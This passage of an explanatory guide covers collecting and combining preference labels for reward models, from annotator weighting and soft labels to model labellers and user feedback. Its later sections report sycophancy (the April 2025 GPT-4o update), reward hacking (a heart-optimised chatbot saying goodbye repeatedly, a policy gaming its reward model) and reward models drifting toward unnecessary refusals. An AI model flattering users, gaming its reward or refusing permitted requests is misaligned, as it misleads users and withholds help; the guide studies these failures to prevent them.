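Suppose Ana, who is right 95% of the time, votes for A, while Ben and Chloe, who are each right 60% of the time, vote for B. Ana's vote has a weight of 2.94, and the other two have weights of 0.41 each. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the probability that A is better is now 89%, even though the majority chose B. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for B counts as evidence for A.

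It helps to estimate each annotator's rates separately for different kinds of answer. If the project records each choice as "left" or "right", an annotator who always picks the left-hand response will do so at the same rate whichever side is better, so their votes will have no weight. Recording choices as "longer" or "shorter" reveals a habit of choosing by length in the same way.

The method fails when the majority is wrong for a shared reason. If one nurse notices a dangerous dose that two colleagues miss, disagreeing with them can lower that nurse's estimated reliability. A group with unusual but legitimate preferences will also look unreliable. Gold items help with the first problem, because the project can set their answers in step 1 and not change them afterward. The second problem has no such remedy, because the method assumes that there is one right answer. In the invented project,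 each annotator has 150 overlap judgments, so even with perfect knowledge of the right answers, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% would be about six points. That is precise enough to decide whose work to review, but not to overturn many individual labels.

**Soft labels.** A soft label keeps the proportion of votes. If y is the share of annotators who chose A, the loss is:

loss = −y log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − y) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

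For a 2–1 vote, the loss is smallest at a score gap of 0.69, which predicts a 67% preference for A. Training this way is equivalent to training on the three labels separately, each with a third of the weight. The method doesn't require deciding who was right, but it treats careless labels the same as differences in taste, and three votes give only a crude estimate of how preferences split. If 80% of people prefer A, a sample of three will be unanimous for A about half the time.

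*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on several datasets. The results below are accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter model. PPE-P is a test set of human preferences.

| Labels and reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
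|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, Bradley-Terry | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft labels, Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Soft labels, mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Same, with extra labels from a DeepSeek model | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four comparisons and lost the other by 4.2 points. They had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning, where policies trained against the majority-label model soon began to exploit its mistakes and got worse.

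**Mean and spread.** A soft label of 50% can mean that everyone finds two responses about equal, or that half the annotators love A and half love B. In both cases, an ordinary reward model learns a gap of zero. A variance-aware model gives each response an average score r and a spread s, and predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the sigmoid, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise choices cannot determine both the scores and the spreads. Doubling every score and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged.

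Their solution is to ask two further questions about each response, whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The thresholds for these are 0 and 1 on the score scale. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its average score and spread are both 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2, because more people strongly dislike it.

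In the experiments, the answers to these questions came from other reward models and language-model judges, not from people. The ordinary reward models did not get these extra labels, so the gains on RewardBench may come from learning a stronger model's judgments and have little to do with spread. The gains on human preferences were small or absent. Without the extra labels, the variance-aware model did about as well as an ordinary one.

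Zhang and colleagues set the scale using the annotators' answers, by assigning ties, slight preferences and significant preferences to fixed ranges of the score gap. Their model was as accurate as an ordinary reward model on MultiPref and somewhat better at spotting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one that was not, it picked out the divisive one 62% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary model trained on every label and 50% for random guessing.

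For the invented project, soft labels are a sensible default for the 2,000 overlap pairs, with majority-vote labels for comparison. The other 8,000 pairs have only one label each, so there is nothing to combine. The project has too few pairs with several labels to justify a variance-aware model, but it should store every individual judgment, because nobody can recover a 2–1 split from a file that records only the winner.

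## Using models as labellers and dividing the work with people

The invented project pays for 14,000 human judgments, and 8,000 of its pairs still get only one label each. A model labeller could judge all 10,000 pairs in an afternoon. Suppose each pair is 3,000 tokens long and the model reads it three times in each order, or 180 million tokens in total. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists a price of $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, so the job would cost $360 plus the charge for output. If people took five minutes per judgment at $20 an hour, the 14,000 human judgments would cost about $23,000.

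In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels on harmlessness with labels from a model that followed a written list of principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on summaries. People preferred the policy trained on model labels to the starting model about 70% of the time, about as often as they preferred one trained on human labels.

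### Setting up a model labeller

A model labeller should get the same guidelines as the annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this and removed only the passages about tools that the models did not have. An invented prompt might read:

> Compare two replies to the last message in this conversation. First write one sentence on what the user wants. Then check each reply against the guidelines below, and name any important claim you cannot verify. Explain your choice in at most five sentences. End with A, B, "neither is acceptable" or "cannot judge".

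The verdict comes last because a language model writes one token at a time, so its reasoning can affect the verdict only if it is written first. More reasoning can help a lot when there is a right answer. Liu and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at low reasoning effort, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high.

Instructions can also conflict. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the model to consider depth and level of detail, but not to let length influence it. The same prompt tells the model to avoid position bias, but the model may still show it.

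Reward-model training can use a probability as well as a winner. If the provider reveals the log probabilities a and b that the model gives to the answers "A" and "B", then:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Log probabilities of −0.2 for "A" and −1.7 for "B" give A an 82% chance. But most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues do not reveal these numbers, and they are not very informative when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written that list A fits the backpack better, it is almost certain to answer "A", even if another run would have argued for B. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers therefore limited such probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

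A simpler method is to run the prompt several times and count the verdicts, so that four out of five for A becomes 80%. This requires some randomness in the model's output. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that models repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Counting verdicts measures how consistently the model chooses A, which may differ from the share of people who would choose A. The project can use the overlap set to check whether about 80% of annotators choose A on pairs where the labeller gives A 80%.

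### When the verdict changes with the order

Repeating a prompt with the responses in the same order cannot show whether a model favours the first one. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B, its verdicts were almost identical, with a reliability of 0.992, yet responses in one position won about 69% of the time. The figure was 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Swapping the order of two responses changes a model's verdict more often when the pair is difficult. The median model changed its verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chat responses, and on 17% of the more difficult pairs in JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 13% and 38%.

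The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. These are invented examples:

| Pair | Chance of A when shown first | Chance of A when shown second | Average | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two packing lists | 95% | 85% | 90% | Soft label of 90% for A |
| Two similar recipes | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | Near-tie |
| Two answers about an eviction date | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | Order-dependent; send to an annotator |

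The recipes and the eviction answers have the same average but need different treatment. The model rates the recipes about equally in either order, but with the eviction answers it confidently picks whichever comes first. Recording a tie for the eviction answers would teach the reward model that 43 days and 73 days are equally good answers to the same sum. The project should therefore store both verdicts and the order that produced each. Throwing out every order-dependent pair would make the training data easier than real conversations, so people should label at least some of these pairs.

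Averaging fixes only order bias. If the model prefers the wrong answer in both orders, the pair will pass this test.

### Length, familiar text and confident mistakes

Length bias was a major complaint about early model labellers. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict, and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their models. They caution that they used only one prompt. The figure is also hard to interpret because longer answers are sometimes more complete, so an accurate labeller should prefer them somewhat more often.

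A stricter test pairs a right answer with a wrong one written in a more attractive style. RM-Bench does this for reward models, which can also serve as labellers. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fell from 80% when the styles matched to 54% when the wrong answer had the better style. The accuracy of their own 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 95% to 86.5%, so better training data can remove much of this bias. The invented project could build a small, similar test from pairs in which the shorter or plainer response is clearly right.

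Models may also favour their own writing. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25 points higher. The researchers thought their data were too limited to prove a bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes later work that links the preference to how familiar the text is to the model. Using a labeller from a different company than the policy is sensible but may not be enough if the two models learned similar prose. For each source of responses, the project should compare the labeller's choices with people's.

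A fluent false answer is harder to guard against. *SLMJury* (2026) asked small models whether solutions were correct. When its three best models erred, roughly 60–65% of the time they had accepted a wrong solution, though this share also depends on how many of the solutions were wrong. A labeller can do better if it works out the answer before it reads the responses, or if it can search the web and run code. For the eviction question, it should count the days first.

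### How closely current models match people

Norman and colleagues tested their 21 models in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning turned off. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Released | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Correct, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% |
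| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% |

The newer models are far better at finding correct answers but hardly any better at matching human preferences. Norman and colleagues stress the gap between the agreement percentages and kappa and attribute it to correction for chance, but that can explain only part of it. If chance agreement were 50%, an agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.70, well above the reported 0.51. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out pairs that people called ties.

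A more important reason for the plateau may be noise in the human labels. If the model is right with probability m, an annotator is right with probability h, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)

With annotators who are right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Accuracy of the model | Agreement with one annotator |
|---|---|
| 70% | 62% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
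| 100% | 80% |

A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with these annotators only 74% of the time, and even a perfect model would agree only 80% of the time. Solving the formula for the model's accuracy gives:

m = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

An agreement of 74% gives 0.54 / 0.6, or 90%. The project could estimate h from gold items if those items are about as difficult as ordinary pairs.

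### Shared mistakes

The formula fails if models and people make the same mistakes. Take the earlier example in which a fifth of the pairs contain a polished wrong answer that fools 80% of annotators. Two invented models are both right on 95% of the other pairs, as the annotators are. One falls for the polished answers as often as people do, and the other spots 90% of them:

| | Model with the same weakness | Model that spots the errors |
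|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 94% |
| Agreement with one annotator | 86% | 78% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 110% | 96% |

The worse model agrees with people more. An estimate above 100% is a clear sign that people and the model share mistakes, but a smaller overlap in errors would give a believable number. An expert who reviews only the disagreements will miss these shared mistakes, so some of the pairs on which people and the model agree need checking too.

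Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the most confident errors of Jev, a specialised grading model, with the median verdict of three language models. The median matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of 84. This is an extreme sample, and some of the errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Across all 92 of Jev's errors on a set of health questions, the three models matched 55.8% of its verdicts, about twice the baseline rate of 27.5%.

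Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. They labelled their 720 pairs of responses by measuring which response was more predictable to each model. Any two models they compared had a weighted kappa of at least 0.75, against 0.43 for people comparing the same responses, and the models mostly disagreed on different pairs than the annotators did. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and several comparisons were between two versions of the same model, so the high agreement is unsurprising. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as a measure of accuracy.

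### A fair comparison with a person

Comparing a model with the annotators' majority vote, but annotators with each other, can make the model look better than it is. Suppose a model and three annotators are each right 80% of the time. The model agrees with the majority vote 74% of the time, while two annotators agree with each other 68% of the time. The six-point gap arises because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label.

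Looking only at disputed pairs exaggerates this. On pairs where three annotators split 2–1, any two of them agree a third of the time by definition. A new person with the same accuracy would agree with each of them 56% of the time on average, and so would the model.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) corrected for these effects in three software tasks, such as rating code summaries. They compared each model with a person, leaving that person's rating out of the reference answer. Overall, the best models from the original studies scored below people on all three tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. GPT-4-turbo had seemed to beat people at judging the content of disputed code summaries, but a person put in its place showed the same apparent advantage.

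The invented project can run a similar test on its overlap set. It takes the pairs on which two annotators agree and counts how often the third annotator and the model each match the agreed answer. If errors are independent, an annotator who is right 80% of the time would match 76% of these answers, and a model that is right 90% of the time would match 85%. The project should run the test separately for each topic and language.

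### Routing each pair to a person or a model

If people and models are good at different pairs, a project can try to send each pair to the better labeller. Miranda and colleagues, who created the MultiPref dataset, proposed a way to do this in 2024 under the name Hybrid Preferences. It starts with pairs that have both a human and a model label:

1. Make many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on a different selection of pairs and model labels on the rest.
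2. Train a reward model on each version and test it on a benchmark.
3. Train a second model to predict the benchmark score from the kinds of pair that received human labels.
4. Use the predictions to choose which pairs people should label.

The share of human labels is not fixed, since the search can work with different budgets. The chosen mixtures of human and model labels produced better reward models than labels from only humans or only models, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests.

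Training many reward models costs little compared with human labelling, but the first step requires thousands of pairs labelled by both people and a model. The router also learns to raise a benchmark score. If the benchmark doesn't measure something the company's users care about, the router's training won't favour sending people the pairs where that matters.

### Sending people the likely mistakes

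Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find labels that a model probably got wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The method ranks the pairs by the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. A wide positive gap suggests that the label is right, and a negative gap means the reward model disagrees with it.
4. It flips the labels with the most negative gaps automatically, and people label the next pairs in the ranking.
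5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, together with the model labels that look reliable. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On the Reddit summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained chatbots with DPO and compared them with the models they had started from:

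| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without human input, five rounds of the same procedure, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, raised accuracy on the Anthropic data only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

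These savings are probably larger than a real project would get, because nobody made new judgments for the experiment. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, after Xu and colleagues had flipped the 20–25% that conflicted with a reward model's predictions. The resulting labels were easy for a reward model to learn, and the simulated annotators always gave them. Real annotators would make mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that this method assigns to people. The percentages also come from large datasets, so 6% of the Anthropic data is almost 10,000 labels, whereas in the invented project it would be 600.

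The method can also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the ranking finds labels that break the usual pattern. If GPT-4o always chose the longer response, for example, the reward model would learn that rule, agree with GPT-4o's labels and give them wide gaps. RLTHF has people check a sample from the confident end of the ranking, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A project should have people check a larger share than that, using randomly chosen pairs.

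### Expanding from a core of human labels

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets, and used a small number of human judgments to decide which of them to trust:

1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it is and what a good response would need.
2. Annotators check these descriptions and label a core set of pairs. They may use search engines and language models but must make the final decision themselves.
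3. A reward model trains on model-labelled pairs, and the human labels show where it goes wrong.
4. For each human-labelled pair, the system finds up to eight similar unlabelled ones. It finds all eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and only three if the model gave the right answer a 70% chance.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The order of the responses is random, and the system combines repeated verdicts from each model before combining the models.
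6. After eight rounds, a separate reward model trained only on human-checked labels helps to filter the remaining millions of pairs, with no further work by people.

The final training set had 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues say people checked fewer than 500,000 of them, or under 2%. The true number may be much lower, since they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000. Each annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

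Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. On a private set of human judgments, it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, versus 74.3% for GPT-4o.

Experiments on the first round suggest that the human labels mattered most. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their result by 0.9 points. In another test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had the descriptions and tools improved it by 3.2.

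Liu and colleagues also had different combinations of labellers redo the human-checked pairs:

| Labeller | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| Same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The annotators who made the reference labels had used descriptions written by language models, and could consult models while they worked. This probably favours any method that uses similar models, so these results do not show that guided models are more accurate than people.

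### What to leave to people

Besides costing less, models can apply a revised guideline to the whole dataset in a day, and they can draw on more knowledge of law, medicine and programming than most annotators have. Liu and colleagues found models more efficient and reliable than people on maths and coding questions.

People are better placed to notice that the guidelines themselves are out of date. If users start to find a once-popular style of reply patronising, a model trained on older preferences may go on rewarding it. An annotator who has faced eviction may also see that a legally correct answer gives a frightened tenant nothing to do next. Independence matters too. If the labeller and the policy learned the same false belief, the labeller will approve the policy's mistake and reinforcement learning will make it more common. (Models can also help to find suspect human labels, as Yeh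 and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested, and the same concern applies there.)

With a model labeller, the invented project could expand from 10,000 pairs to 40,000 without buying more human judgments. The model would label all of them in both orders, and people would make their 14,000 judgments as follows:

| Use of human judgments (invented) | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Overlap set, 2,000 pairs with three annotators each | 6,000 |
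| Random pairs, judged once | 4,000 |
| Order-dependent pairs and likely model mistakes | 4,000 |

Annotators should not see the labelling model's verdict before they choose. The held-out set should come from the random pairs and use only human labels, because a reward model tested on the labelling model's verdicts would score well for copying that model's mistakes. If the labelling model does worse than a held-out annotator on some topic, the project should leave the model's labels on that topic out of training and send more of those pairs to people.

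## Reading preferences from what users do

Before any annotator saw the conversation, the Lisbon user complained about the first packing list and thanked the chatbot for the second. A project could treat both reactions as labels. They take almost no effort to collect, and they come from the person whose preferences annotators otherwise have to guess.

| User signal | What it yields | Main difficulty |
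|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses shown side by side | A comparison pair with a winner | Interrupts the user |
| Regenerated answer | Two responses to one snippet, often without a clear winner | The user may only want a second version |
| Correction or complaint in the next message | A low score for one response | The message may add facts the chatbot didn't have |
| Thanks or praise in the next message | A high score for one response | Rare |
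| Thumbs up or down, heart or other emoji | A score for one response | Few people click |
| Copying or sharing | A high score for one response | Not copying means little |
| Continuing or leaving | A weak score for one response | People leave when satisfied and when annoyed |

The twelve-item and thirty-item lists in the Lisbon conversation don't form a true comparison pair, because they answer different snippets. The chatbot wrote the shorter list after learning about the small backpack, so marking it as chosen and the longer one as rejected would penalise the longer list for ignoring something the user had not yet mentioned. True comparison pairs come only from side-by-side choices, and from regenerated answers when the user shows which version was better.

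Single scores need a different loss. If y is 1 for a liked response and 0 for a disliked one, and p is the model's predicted chance that the user liked it, then:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A model trained this way learns scores that are meant to be comparable across snippets, unlike scores from Bradley-Terry training. However, it can also lower its loss by learning which topics or moods attract praise. In a comparison pair, those features are the same for both responses and cancel out.

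### Labels from the next message

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' replies in WildChat without hiring annotators. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a manual check, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response. The rest were relevant follow-up questions, which might contain implicit feedback.

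The full procedure had six steps:

1. Keep English and Chinese conversations, and remove those that need images, external documents or tools.
2. Have gpt-oss-120b place each follow-up on one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction.
3. Recover implicit praise. If a neutral message closely resembles a positive one from the same user within two turns, count it as positive too. This added 12,310 instances.
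4. Check complaints about refusals. If the chatbot was right to refuse a harmful request, correct the negative label. This changed about 572 labels.
5. Drop the messages that are still neutral, which leaves about 186,000 instances.
6. Train the reward model on the four remaining levels, numbered 1 to 4.

The last step uses ordinal regression, which treats the levels as ordered but does not assume equal distances between them. The reward model estimates the chance that a label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these up:

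score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

Some of these labels probably reflect gpt-oss-120b's own opinion of the response. The overall strategy was to default to neutral, but when the user's message was unclear, the prompt also allowed the model to judge the response itself and mark a good one as positive engagement or a poor one as a rejection. Praise made up about 6% of the clear reactions in the first sample and nearly 30% in the finished dataset. The second figure is an estimate based on the 12,310 recovered instances, which enlarged the positive group by 29%. The recovery step explains only part of the increase, and letting the model judge responses may explain much of the rest.

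The refusal check had a far larger effect than its size suggests. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench with and without steps 3 and 4:

| Training data | Chat | Harmful requests, where refusing is right | Harmless requests, where answering is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.3% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without recovered praise | 77.3% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the refusal check | 80.0% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
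| Without either | 77.0% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Users rarely thank a chatbot for refusing, so without the check, the reward model learned to prefer an answer to a refusal for almost any request. With the check, it got 28% of the harmless requests wrong, up from 3%. Peng and colleagues present the check as a way to remove noise, but it also made the reward model much more favourable to unnecessary refusals. A project that copies this step should test the reward model on both harmful and harmless requests.

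The finished 8-billion-parameter WildReward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model. The best of the eight older reward models in the comparison scored 62.8%. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size, from the previous section, scored 86.5% on the same kind of test. On pairs judged by people, WildReward scored 62.5%, slightly below the best older model's 64.6%.

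Peng and colleagues found that reward models were consistently more accurate when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. This is another reason to limit how many labels come from any one person.

### Why similar data gave mixed results

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got much less encouraging results from WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took requests whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, either from scratch or with the complaint shown to it. Then they trained two 7-billion-parameter chatbots to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random requests, and tried KTO, a method that makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely.

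These are the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised responses, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
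| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A chatbot trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. In the Lisbon case, it would learn to give a short list to someone who had asked for a full one.

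The two projects' results conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues used 186,000 instances to train a reward model, which can learn from bad responses without imitating them. Liu and colleagues trained chatbots directly, using 20,000 conversations for each comparison. Most of the chatbots' gains came from copying a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, so user complaints could help only by adding information that its responses didn't already provide.

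They also counted different things as feedback. Liu and colleagues included rephrased requests and requests for clarification, and manually labelled about nine in ten WildChat follow-ups as some type of feedback, compared with 18% in Peng's first sample. The broader definition was hard to apply automatically. On fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. That many labelling errors could hide a useful signal.

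One missing comparison would help to show whether WildReward benefits mainly from users' replies or from the model labeller. In it, gpt-oss-120b would grade the same WildChat responses without seeing what users said next, and a second reward model would be trained on those grades. If the second model did as well as WildReward, most of the benefit would come from the labeller.

Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than random prompts, partly because people praise chatbots for going along with requests they should have refused. Under 1% of WildChat responses were refusals. If that rate holds in Peng's data, the 186,000 instances contain fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the 572 corrected labels cover at least 30% of them. That would explain how so few corrections could change the reward model's behaviour so much.

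### Hearts, thumbs and farewells

Reactions that users click are harder to misread, but they are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. They raised the share of responses with a heart to 10% in a set of a million, and trained a model on that set to predict hearts. They then used the model's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety.

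| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But a 28% increase means only 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100, and helpfulness scores fell by 16% at the higher weight. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data, and the most heavily optimised chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. The predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Like WildReward without its check, it penalised proper refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

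In the character chatbot project described earlier, Nie and colleagues tried five signals: continuing within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. They found four biases:

- Users often skip a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs cluster at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights, which rewards flattery.
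- The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between uses such as romantic roleplay and image generation. The model can predict it by recognising the use, without judging the response.
- A user's mood carries over from earlier turns, so the model may give the last response credit for something the chatbot did before.

The last two biases matter less when a model only ranks responses to the same snippet, since the candidates share a topic and a history. The first two can still distort the ranking, because one candidate may be a long answer or a warm farewell.

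Nie and colleagues decided against using these signals as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of a failed release in which the policy had learned to raise its reward model's scores more than to satisfy users. The release's predicted win rate on user traffic rose to 70.7%, above the usual 50–65%, but average engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

They kept two signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs up, as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. For each prompt, a model writes several responses, and the best-ranked one can become an example for the next chatbot to imitate. Ranking can still favour a needless farewell, but only if one of the candidates contains it. Reinforcement learning would keep making farewells more common as long as they scored well.

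### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward flattery worse. This was the company's own early assessment, and no published experiment isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

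OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. Its user tests included thumbs ratings, so it was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal it had trained on. Held-out thumbs ratings have the same weakness, because they can show that people approve of a response but not that the response was good for them.

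OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter statement that came first, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. After the incident, OpenAI also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user metrics look good;
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
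- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target, but it is harder to turn into a label. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user comes back are much harder to predict from a single response.

Later experiments support the idea that approval and quality can differ. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with it. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the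 others. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time on one benchmark. In this experiment, disagreeing with users lowered their approval more than extra flattery raised it.

Choices between chatbots can have the same bias. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side choice gives a true pair, but people may still choose the response that feels nicer.

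Thumbs ratings also can't reflect mistakes that users never notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Approval was lower where the chatbot had influenced a user's actions or value judgments, and those users often expressed regret. Approval did not drop where users had apparently adopted a false belief. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better response.

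### Correcting for silence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out two faults in the obvious way to train on thumbs, hearts or copying, which is to count every response without a reaction as disliked. Satisfied users often do nothing, and the chance that they react varies with the kind of response. For example, people copy facts into documents but seldom copy a friendly chat.

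An invented example has 1,000 responses of each kind:

| | Factual answers | Friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that users liked | 700 | 900 |
| Chance that a satisfied user copies | 50% | 5% |
| Copied | 350 | 45 |
| Not copied | 650 | 955 |
| Liked, among those not copied | 350 (54%) | 855 (90%) |

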